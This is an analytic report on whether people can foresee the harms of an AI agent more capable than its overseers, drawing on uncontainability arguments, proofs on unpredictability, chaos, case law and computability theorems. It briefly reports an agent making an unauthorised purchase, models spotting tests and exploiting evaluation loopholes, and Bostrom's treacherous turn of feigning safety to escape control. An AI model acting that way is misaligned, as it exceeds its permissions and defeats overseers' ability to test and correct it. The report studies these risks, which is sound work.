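# Can people foresee the harms of an AI system that is more capable than they are but limited in what it can reach?

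## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that can answer questions and also act on someone's behalf, such as by reading files, running code, writing messages or paying for things. Companies now give agents work that the agents do better or faster than the staff who supervise them. Before a company does this, somebody usually has to judge what could go wrong, and it's unclear whether people can judge that for a system that outperforms them.

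A common argument holds that people cannot foresee all the harms a more capable AI system might cause. To list every way a cleverer planner might cause damage, a person would have to be able to find the planner's plans, and anyone who could do that would be as clever as the planner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people cannot hold in mind all the strategies an agent might use in a domain. The argument is strongest in a "rich" domain, one with too many options to search and no known rules that exclude the outcomes people fear. But the agents that companies deploy have only some tools, and someone can usually switch them off. How much of the argument still holds under those restrictions is an open question.

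The answer matters because permission to deploy a system often depends on someone's claim to know what it might do. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most heavily trained models, requires large developers to publish and follow an account of how they review their assessments of catastrophic risks when they decide whether to deploy. The law's text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of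 the developer's or user's control. Read literally, this definition excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen.

The European Union's AI Act also relies on the word "foreseeable". Its risk management rule, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Providers must also evaluate other risks that turn up in data from actual use, which suggests that the first list will be incomplete. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" without explaining what makes something reasonably foreseeable. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

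### Weaker party and stronger system

In this report, the *weaker party* is the people or institutions who must judge such a system, and the *stronger system* is the system itself. "Weaker" means only that the system outperforms them at the tasks in question. A bank whose coding agent writes better software than any of its engineers is the weaker party, even though the bank owns the servers and can cut the power. "Stronger" means that the system finds better plans than the weaker party in some domain, though not necessarily in all.

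People who call a system "limited" can mean that it is limited in ability or in *reach*, which is everything it can affect, directly or through people and other software. A chess engine that beats every human player is limited in ability because it can do nothing else, and more tools would not help it form a harmful plan outside chess. A general model that can plan, argue and write software is limited in reach if its owner has connected it only to a text box. It may well be able to form a harmful plan but lack the means to carry it out, unless it finds a person who has them.

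Limits on ability are hard to pin down in general models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call capabilities "jagged" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to guide. They report that leading systems could answer expert-level mathematics questions and still struggle to count the objects in a picture. Specific examples like this date quickly, but the weaker party still has a practical difficulty, because failure at an easy task is poor evidence of failure at a hard one. Direct reach is easier to check because the weaker party sets it. For example, whoever installs an agent can look up which accounts it can open.

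### Context, affordances, permissions and shutdown

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, take advantage of that difference in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They found no consensus on which abilities a system would need in order to escape human control, on what those abilities consist of, or on the level at which they become dangerous. They therefore turned to the system's surroundings, which they describe in three terms:

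- *Deployment context* is the intended use together with the environment. One military system might transliterate archive documents while another selects targets. The environment is the same, but only the targeting system works in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context.
- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code.
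- *Permissions* are authorizations to use those affordances in certain ways. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read posts, yet lack permission to publish. Permission to publish, in turn, is worth nothing to an agent that cannot open the site.

Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but they call affordances "access" and replace deployment context with the "criticality" of the systems that the AI interacts with.

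The playbook is about large disasters and classes smaller mishaps as "deviation". One of those mishaps shows that "permission" can mean either authorization to act or the technical ability to act. A user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought it without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent before irreversible actions. Nobody had authorized the purchase, but nothing blocked it. For the purposes of foresight, a *limit* is something that actually restricts what a system can affect, such as a missing tool, a permission that the surrounding software withholds, a spending cap, or a means of shutdown. An instruction is much weaker because it works only as long as the system follows it.

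Stix and colleagues advise deployers to grant only what the task needs, a rule that security engineers call least privilege, and to "consider every action that the affordance could enable", along with the bad consequences, for any affordance they grant. A deployer could reasonably do this for a spam filter in an afternoon, but the common argument is that nobody can do it for a stronger system. Stix and colleagues partly agree. They expect that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant further permissions, or get around the restrictions "in a way we cannot currently foresee".

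Their three terms cover what a system can touch and what it may do there. Shutdown adds a limit on how long it can run. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. It separately requires that they can disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Separating the two is sensible because halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

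A switch also needs someone to press it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used public records to model a structure of control over AI. It found an authority to pause or restrict, but no named person or body to exercise it. It also found a named controller who could expand a deployment, but none who could scale one back.

### An office agent

Suppose a firm installs an AI agent that writes and negotiates better than anyone in the firm. The agent reads a mailbox, writes drafts that a person sends, and may spend up to 500 dollars a day. Staff can stop it within ten minutes.

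The staff might try to foresee the *exact action*, such as the sentence the agent will write to a supplier next Tuesday. They will mostly fail, and if they could do this reliably they would hardly need the agent. They might instead try to foresee a *route*, the sequence of steps that leads to a harm. For instance, the agent misreads an old invoice and drafts a letter with the wrong bank details, a clerk sends it, and a customer pays a stranger. Or they might try to foresee only the *kind of harm* and its size, such as lost money up to a certain amount, whatever the route. Someone who doesn't know how a burglar will get in can still say fairly well what there is to steal. California's definition of catastrophic risk mostly works at this level. It sets thresholds for deaths, injuries and dollars and lists a few broad kinds of conduct, but it doesn't specify the detailed routes.

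An example from Stix and colleagues shows how far ordinary thought gets in finding routes to harm. They considered an agent similar to the office agent, which manages an inbox, can send and delete mail by itself, and has access to the internet, a calendar and the user's files. They removed internet access, because the user can supply whatever information a reply needs, and deletion, because archiving clears an inbox just as well and leaves the mail recoverable. They then considered the risks of the remaining tools. An agent with access to the whole file system could attach any file to an email, so they suggest limiting it to a single shared folder or having the user approve each message. A calendar exposes private appointments, but a view showing only free and busy times does not. Attachments can carry malware, so the agent could download none, or only less risky file types.

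Foreseeing these harms took no superhuman ability, only a patient look at what each tool does. A careful person would think of them anyway, so the exercise is weak evidence about the harms a careful person would miss. Stix and colleagues call their analysis a snapshot and deliberately leave out attackers who hijack the agent through instructions in incoming mail. The office staff would have to consider those attackers, because their agent reads whatever strangers send it.

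### Listing harms and capping harm

*Listing harms* means naming in advance the routes by which a system could do damage, which is mostly what Stix and colleagues did with the inbox. *Capping harm* means showing that the damage cannot exceed some size, whatever the route.

Spending is the clearest case. If the payment provider declines every charge that would take the day's total above 500 dollars, the agent can spend at most 500 × *d* dollars in *d* days. If staff check the account once a week, the agent can spend at most 3,500 dollars between checks. Nobody could list every way to waste that money, but the limit holds without such a list, however capable the agent is. Even a long list would not set a limit, because a way of wasting money that nobody thought of could lose more than the worst one on the list.

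The cap limits the dollars charged, but not what the purchase goes on to do. With 500 dollars, the agent can rent a server or start a subscription whose terms commit the firm for a year. The cap can also fail. If the provider applies the limit to each card separately and the agent can request a second card, the maximum charge doubles. The staff therefore still need foresight, but of a narrower sort. They have to work out how a payment limit might break, which is a question about payment software and contracts, but they can leave aside most of what a clever planner might think of to buy.

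The harm from the drafts can't be calculated this way, because a draft does harm only when someone acts on it. A manager might read one and sign a lease, dismiss someone, or forward it to a client who acts on it. The harm depends on what the reader has the authority to do, so that authority becomes part of the agent's reach. The person who presses "send" will catch a crude mistake, but it is much less clear that they can catch bad advice from a system that negotiates better than they do. The ten-minute stop helps only once somebody raises the alarm, which may not happen for months if the letter looked sensible.

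| Possible harm from the office agent | Cap | What the cap depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Money it spends | 500 dollars a day | The payment provider enforces the limit; staff check the account |
| Mail it deletes | Zero | The mailbox software gives it no power to delete |
| Confidential mail it reveals in a draft | The contents of the mailbox, with no figure for the consequences | What people keep in the mailbox; how well the sender checks |
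| What readers do because of a draft | None that is obvious | The readers' authority and judgement |

A firm could cap the last row, for example by requiring a second signature on any contract above 10,000 dollars. But that limit would apply to the staff, and it would cover only contracts.

### What the kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can expose a bad inference, such as the step from "nobody here can think of a way" to "there is no way", but it can't establish how often a real system with few tools finds one. A theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions, however capable the system is, but someone has to check whether the software in a particular office meets them.

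Researchers can handicap a chess engine, or confine a model to text, and measure what it still achieves. The results apply to that set-up, and it takes judgement to infer from a chess result what a system could do with access to a mailbox. Bengio and colleagues also reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for language models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. This weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model may have refrained from harm only because it recognized the test, whereas harmful behaviour in a test certainly shows that the model is capable of it.

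Expert hazard analysis produces a list of problems but does not show how many it missed. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found about 50 completeness and consistency issues in its model of control, each of which a person could fix, but there may be more. Developers use tests and expert analysis to support a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An *inability argument* is a form of safety case in which the developer claims that the system lacks an ability it would need to cause severe harm. This argument is about the system's abilities, not its reach, and the developer has to make it again for a more capable model.

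Incident records are the most direct evidence because they contain routes that actually led to harm, including some that nobody had listed. But they cover only what somebody noticed and reported, and without a count of uneventful deployments, they can't show how often deployments cause harm. The timing of past accidents can show whether people with a switch reached it soon enough, but only at the speed of the systems then in use. Both kinds of evidence become available only after the damage is done. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

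## The argument that a smarter agent's plans cannot be listed in advance

People can examine this philosophical argument before anything goes wrong, whereas incident records exist only afterward. The argument grew out of a difficulty in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and computer scientist, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but has to think of the genius's plan before describing it.

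Yudkowsky applies the same point to machines. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well, simply by making the predicted moves. It follows, according to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to guess its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did. (Arbital was an online reference work that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on AI.)

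Applied to the harms of an AI system, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The stronger system finds better plans than the weaker party in the domain where it works.
2. Anyone who could predict all its actions exactly could match it by copying them, so the weaker party cannot predict them all.
3. The domain is rich, so the weaker party can neither search all the options nor point to known rules that exclude the outcomes it fears.
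4. Some of the options that the weaker party fails to find, or fails to follow through to their consequences, may lead to serious harm.
5. Therefore the weaker party's list of harms may omit a serious one, and the weaker party cannot check that it doesn't.

Deep Blue illustrates the second premise well, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. Predicting Deep Blue's move takes great skill, but even a beginner can list its legal moves. If there are 20, the list is certain to contain the one it plays, and a beginner who gives each move a probability of 5 per cent is even well calibrated, as Arbital points out. The beginner still loses, because they can't work out where each move leads. So a list of harms can fail either because nobody can write out the options or because nobody can trace their effects, and how likely it is to fail depends on the domain.

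Yudkowsky describes both failures in *AGI Ruin*, an essay last updated in May 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded. He writes that a powerful AI searches parts of the option space that people don't, and that its outputs pass through a vast and partly unknown world before they have consequences. He adds that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. This is too strong as a general rule, because a program can solve sudoku far faster than any person, and a person can still check a finished grid and see everything that follows from it. But sudoku is a closed puzzle, and Yudkowsky is writing about plans that act on the world.

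### Uncontainable agents and rich domains

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind, and it doesn't have to be smarter than they are to qualify. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* mentions a program that is less competent than a human overall but searches a part of the option space that humans handle badly. Such a program could still surprise people, and Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things involve programs like this. The first premise is therefore stronger than it needs to be, and a firm can't dismiss the problem by showing that its agent is no smarter overall than its staff.

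Whether a domain is rich depends on who is judging it and what they fear. Nobody can search all chess games, but no sequence of legal moves can empty a bank account. Proponents of the argument have sketched a rough scale of richness that runs from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game through chess, Go, tic-tac-toe played in the real world, the human brain and the internet to the world as a whole. They rank real-world tic-tac-toe above Go because the players have bodies and the table is in a room.

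The strong form of uncontainability concerns plans that people wouldn't recognize as workable even if they saw them. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to them. But even a perfect drawing of an air conditioner wouldn't convince them that cold air would come out, because the machine relies on facts they don't know, such as how a gas changes temperature with pressure. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts its overseers don't and can use them to form plans that they couldn't identify in advance as likely to work.

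If people cannot list an agent's plans in advance, having a person approve each action gives much less protection, since the reviewer might read a harmful plan and not recognize the harm. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be worst where the system acts on people. In *AGI Ruin* he says that people understand human thought very poorly, and he cites hypnosis, optical illusions and psychosis as signs of how oddly minds can respond. Experiments on persuasion can partly answer whether a text-only system can exploit its readers in that way.

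There are two main arguments that people should expect strong uncontainability. The first is that domains such as human psychology are rich, and earlier discoveries in them often came as a surprise. The second is historical. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, although they belonged to the same species, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws. Chess provides some evidence on the other side. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that experts can mostly follow the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman game-playing program. They can give the reasons for and against a move, though not always why the program preferred it to another. Moves that baffle them are rare, and many of these make sense once the experts play out a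 few variations. But experts and AlphaZero know the same rules, while the historical argument concerns agents that know laws their overseers don't, so chess provides little evidence about it.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the argument into a short proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But by definition nobody is, so the supposition is false.

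The proof reaches a contradiction only if the person predicts every decision. Anyone can predict a superintelligence's answer to seven times eight. A person who correctly predicted 999 of its 1,000 decisions needn't be as smart as the system, because the remaining decision might be the one where it found something better. The proof therefore rules out complete prediction, but it doesn't show how many decisions will surprise people or how many of those will do harm. Yampolskiy claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict specific actions, and says that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

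The proof also concerns a person working without tools. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes that qualification explicitly, as well as a second one, that the domain must be too complicated for perfect play. A reader of the page objected that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict each move. By hand this would take absurdly long, but a second computer can do it easily. The firm with the office agent could run a copy of it on yesterday's mail and read the drafts before connecting it to the real mailbox. The staff would then have good predictions without having become better negotiators. Their predictions would be only as good as the match between yesterday's mail and tomorrow's, and someone would still have to judge what the drafts might lead to. (Whether anyone can predict a program's behaviour without running it is a separate matter, on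 which there are undecidability theorems.)

People can also predict at a coarser level. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of a physical process can be predictable even when nobody can compute its exact course by a shortcut. Similarly, a bank can't predict the wording of a letter but may be able to predict that no letter will move money by itself.

Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that AI can never be completely safe, though people can make it safer. This doesn't follow for every system, because a system can be unpredictable and safe if all the options it might choose from are harmless. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts something close to this for a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which he says people can verify from its source code and fully control. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly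 improves itself, and regards confinement and off switches as temporary measures at best against it. His conclusions are much less informative about an agent with a mailbox and a 500-dollar limit.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky accepts that people can know some things about a smarter agent. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He can do this without knowing the route, or even where in the city they started, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

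Arbital calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty". As people become more convinced of an agent's ability, they become less sure of its exact actions and surer of the final outcome. A second imaginary player, RandomBlue, shows that forecasting the outcome takes more than guessing each move. Suppose you assign probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves on each turn, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, you expect to win sooner, but if Deep Blue makes one, you should worry, because it has probably found something you missed.

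The same reasoning applies to an odd action by an office agent, except that chess players know what Deep Blue is trying to achieve, while a firm may not know its agent's goals. If the firm knows only that the agent is good at reaching its goals, it can predict that they will be met, but it can't be reassured by this without knowing what they are. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the smarter an AI steering the real world is, the more confidently one can predict that it will get where it is steering. So people may be able to foresee a disaster without being able to name any of the steps leading to it.

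People can sometimes rule out actions even when they can't predict which action an agent will choose. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out when an observer can do this. Their agent chooses whatever it believes will produce the highest average score. The observer knows which score the agent pursues and has watched it in one environment, where the agent has learned the true effects of its choices. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can prove that it will avoid at least one option, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

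One example from Bellot and colleagues is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Hospitals now want to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that gives everyone that reading. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment once the drug changed their reading. Treatment 1 would succeed in at least 40 per cent of all patients, if it failed in everyone unobserved, and at most 100 per cent. For treatment 0 the range is 20 to 80 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't exclude either choice, even though treatment 1 did better in the data. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit the data equally well and lead the AI to opposite decisions.

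With different data, the observer could rule out one of the treatments. Suppose 90 per cent of patients naturally had the reading, and treatment 1 worked in all of them while treatment 0 worked in none. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 90 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in at most 10 per cent, so an AI that had learned these facts would never choose treatment 0, whatever its internal design. Bellot and colleagues say that weak predictability is an important safety guarantee if the excluded option is the dangerous one. But the observer must know what the AI is maximizing and start with a list of its possible decisions. Making that list is trivial for two treatments but is the hard part in a rich domain.

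### Tic-tac-toe in the real world

Proponents of the argument accept that no agent is strongly uncontainable in every domain. In some domains, more intelligence eventually stops helping. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Well-tested science also implies limits. Even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents, since chemists know the rules of such reactions precisely and understand where they come from. More speculatively, the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence against some surprises in physics, such as faster-than-light travel.

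Defenders of the argument reply that tic-tac-toe is always played in the physical world, not a purely logical one. Arbital gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Likewise, a chess player could bribe the referee, drug the opponent or move a piece while nobody was looking. A list of legal moves would omit all of these actions, even though they could help a player win.

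The radio example has a real precedent in an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and keeps the best. The search was supposed to design a clock circuit but instead used the transistors as a radio. This is good evidence that a search can find physical routes its designers hadn't considered, even without great intelligence. But the designers had let the search rearrange a physical circuit, which a program on an ordinary server normally can't do. The anecdote doesn't show how often a program without that access finds an equivalent trick.

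Proponents also say people should assign a probability of at least one in three to any superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a very restricted "oracle". This oracle only reports whether statements are provable from a standard set of mathematical axioms. The figure gives a definite meaning to the vague claim that almost all real-world domains might be rich. It is best read as a statement of how cautious proponents think people should be, because it doesn't come from a count of cases or a calculation. It applies to superintelligences, and proponents give no corresponding figure for a system that is better than its overseers at negotiating or coding.

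A one-in-three risk would be far too high for a system that could kill people, but perhaps tolerable for one that could waste 500 dollars, provided the 500-dollar limit holds. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) gives the example of a chimp that might feel safe from humans up a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The chimp has tried to limit the harm instead of listing the ways it could happen, but it is wrong about what can reach a treetop. A payment limit can fail in the same way if people are wrong about how payments work. But people are better placed than the chimp because they designed the payment system and can read its documentation.

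### Chaos as a limit on any planner

Some researchers have looked for limits that would bind even the most intelligent agent. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, base theirs on chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially with time. Weather is a familiar example, and after about ten days, simulations of it do worse than guessing from historical climate data. More intelligence can't recover information that nobody could measure.

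Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked through the example of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 centimetres between them, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing among them. If the ball's position is uncertain by a small distance *e*, the disk's curvature makes the angle of its surface at the point of contact uncertain by at least *e*/*R*. Reflection doubles the uncertainty in the angle to at least 2*e*/*R*. When the ball reaches the next disk, its position is uncertain by at least 2*Le*/*R*, which for these sizes is 5*e*. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty in position by at least five.

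If the player could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces would be 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player couldn't tell whether the ball would hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better. Because the error grows exponentially, aiming a thousand times more precisely adds only about four predictable bounces.

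Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person, because it couldn't predict how the person would respond to each message. They acknowledge that much about chaos in the brain as a whole is unresolved.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes two further obstacles to prediction that concern other agents. Large-scale deployment of capable AI creates unprecedented strategic situations, so past data are a poor guide to them. People may also change their behaviour if they expect a system to predict it. For example, a supplier might bargain differently after learning that the firm's letters come from an AI negotiator.

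Critics reply that a capable agent can choose plans that don't depend on such predictions. In Heninger's own account of pinball, for example, professional players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that this kind of argument tends to prove too much, since people also live in a chaotic world and can't predict much of it, but still make plans that work. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a repost of Heninger's calculation, says that the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. A driver, for instance, doesn't have to predict every gust of wind, because they can keep correcting the steering.

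These replies defeat the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless. AI Impacts doesn't go that far. Its wiki says that such arguments suggest a smaller gap in skill than one might expect, but not one close to zero. Chaos still matters for limited systems, because steering requires continued contact. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post noted that a chaotic system stops following its controller's instructions once the controller loses its connection to it. An agent that can watch and respond for months can correct its mistakes, but one that may send only one message and never sees the reply has to get everything right in advance. Cutting off feedback therefore prevents some harms that depend on steering, though one message may still be enough to cause harm.

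In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander extrapolates from earlier improvements in forecasting and chess to estimate how much better than people the best possible AI forecasters could be. Where a prediction market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event is going to happen, he estimates that these forecasters would on average give it 54 to 62 per cent. These rough figures suggest that a superhuman system might gain only a modest advantage from foresight about world events, but they are little evidence of how well it could plan where it can intervene. Chaos also doesn't protect anyone from accidents, because an agent can cause damage that neither it nor its overseers can predict.

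### What follows from seeing no danger

Suppose the staff search carefully for ways the office agent could cause a disaster and find none. Should this reassure them? The legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher examines a similar inference in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (*Minds and Machines*), which compares a debate about AI with one about whether God exists.

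The philosopher William Rowe described a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that the suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and that this is evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. "Sceptical theists" deny that suffering is probably unnecessary just because it seems so. They say humans know only some of the goods and evils there are, so God may have reasons that people can't grasp.

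Danaher finds the same reasoning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics of Bostrom's warnings had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a closed environment, testing it many times and releasing it only if it seemed safe. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI might behave well during the tests to get out, then change its behaviour once nobody could stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". Like the sceptical theist, he argues that when a mind is far superior to ours, we cannot infer how things are from how they seem.

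Both positions have awkward consequences. Just as a sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child in the woods may have to wonder whether the suffering serves some greater good, someone who takes the treacherous turn seriously may have to wonder whether an AI that seems too weak to be dangerous is only pretending. Writing in the mid-2010s, Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz program Watson might already be doing this. If that is absurd, perhaps people should abandon or revise the idea of a treacherous turn, much as they ignore Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. But if Bostrom is right to consider such possibilities, people should be even more worried than he is and should probably stop AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, and says the debate first needs a standard for which possibilities to take seriously.

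The absurdity is less obvious now. Bengio and colleagues reported that language models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves differently under test is no longer purely hypothetical. What people observe about an AI can still be evidence, though. Seeing no sign of a danger usually counts as evidence against it if people would probably have noticed it. For example, a quick look round a room is excellent evidence that it contains no piano, but almost worthless as evidence that it contains no bacteria.

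By this test, the staff learn little from seeing no danger in the office agent's manners or motives, since a clever agent could hide what was wrong with them. They learn much more from seeing that it has no delete permission, because they can inspect the mailbox software and try a deletion themselves. In Danaher's two examples, a self-driving car can kill someone whether or not it is hiding its intelligence, while Watson in a quiz studio could do little more than give answers. People can therefore worry about hidden abilities without being equally suspicious of every machine.

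### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Courts have long had to decide how much of an accident a careful person must be able to foresee. *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963, concerned an accident in Edinburgh in November 1958. Post Office workmen went for tea and left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent to explore. The younger boy tripped over the lamp, which fell into the hole and broke. Paraffin vapour exploded, sending flames 30 feet into the air, and the boy fell into the hole and was badly burned.

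The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion. The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason, but the House of Lords allowed his appeal. Anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, and an explosion was only an unusual way for that to happen. Lord Reid said that a defender can escape liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable. Lord Pearce thought it unfair to demand much precision, "since the facets of misadventure are innumerable". The argument about smarter agents has nearly the same premise, but Lord Pearce concluded from it that the law doesn't require anyone to list all the ways an accident might happen.

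The judgment settles who must pay after an accident, so it can't prove that people will foresee enough to prevent one. But the facts of the case show how foreseeing the kind of harm can be enough to prevent it. Lord Morris said the workmen should have left someone in charge to keep inquisitive children out. A watchman who sent the boys home would have prevented the explosion without knowing anything about paraffin vapour.

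The air conditioner example has the same structure. People in the 11th century couldn't have understood how the machine worked, but they knew what a cold house was. If they had feared cold houses, they could have named the harm and felt it for themselves. Strong uncontainability mainly makes it hard to foresee how a harm would come about. It also makes it hard to foresee the kind of harm if unknown facts make possible some injury that people have no concept of, but the air conditioner isn't an example of that.

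The legal approach has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. First, the law doesn't require anyone to foresee the extent of the damage. Lord Reid held that a defender is liable even if the damage is much greater than expected, but a firm deciding whether to install an agent cares a great deal whether it could lose 500 dollars or 5 million. Second, whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how people describe the kind of harm, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions*. The Scottish courts treated an explosion as a different kind of event from a fire, while Lord Jenkins found the distinction too fine. Every harm is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "something goes wrong", but nobody could choose a precaution on that basis. "The firm loses money" is narrow enough to suggest a spending limit and broad enough to cover frauds that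 nobody has thought of.

A spending limit lets the staff rule out an outcome, even though the agent can still find better plans than they can and they still can't predict all its actions. Chemistry rules out turning lead into gold in much the same way, but software enforces the spending limit, and software can have bugs. Removing a tool reduces the number of options instead. Chess games in which the stronger player starts with missing pieces give some idea of how much this weakens that player. Both restrictions are reasons to doubt the premise that the options open to the system form a rich domain.

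## What theorems show about predicting programs and limiting their permissions

An AI agent is a program, and so is the payment software that enforces its spending limit. Staff may be unable to follow a stronger system's plans, and no tool can read the code of every possible program and correctly tell them, before anyone runs it, whether that program will ever do harm. The proof is about tools that must handle every program, but a firm has to judge only the few that it installs.

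### Why no tool can check every program

The oldest result of this kind concerns a simpler question than harm: whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because someone who has waited a year can't tell whether it would have stopped a day later. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure answers the question correctly for every program and every input. Computer scientists call it the *halting problem*. A modern version of the proof goes like this:

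1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. It takes the code of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use the checker to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the code of some program and has the checker predict what that program does when its input is its own code. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.
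3. Run Contrary on its own code. It does the opposite of whatever the checker predicted, so the checker was wrong. A perfect checker therefore can't exist.

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some procedure always finishes with the right answer, and *undecidable* if none does. Unlike Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence, this proof doesn't depend on who is cleverer, so even a superintelligence couldn't write a perfect checker.

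Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program ever orders a payment. Rice's theorem doesn't cover whether the code contains the word "payment", because that is a property of the text, which anyone can search. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to a "universal alignment verifier", a procedure that decides for any given program whether its behaviour counts as safe. Nobody can build one if at least one possible behaviour is safe and at least one is unsafe.

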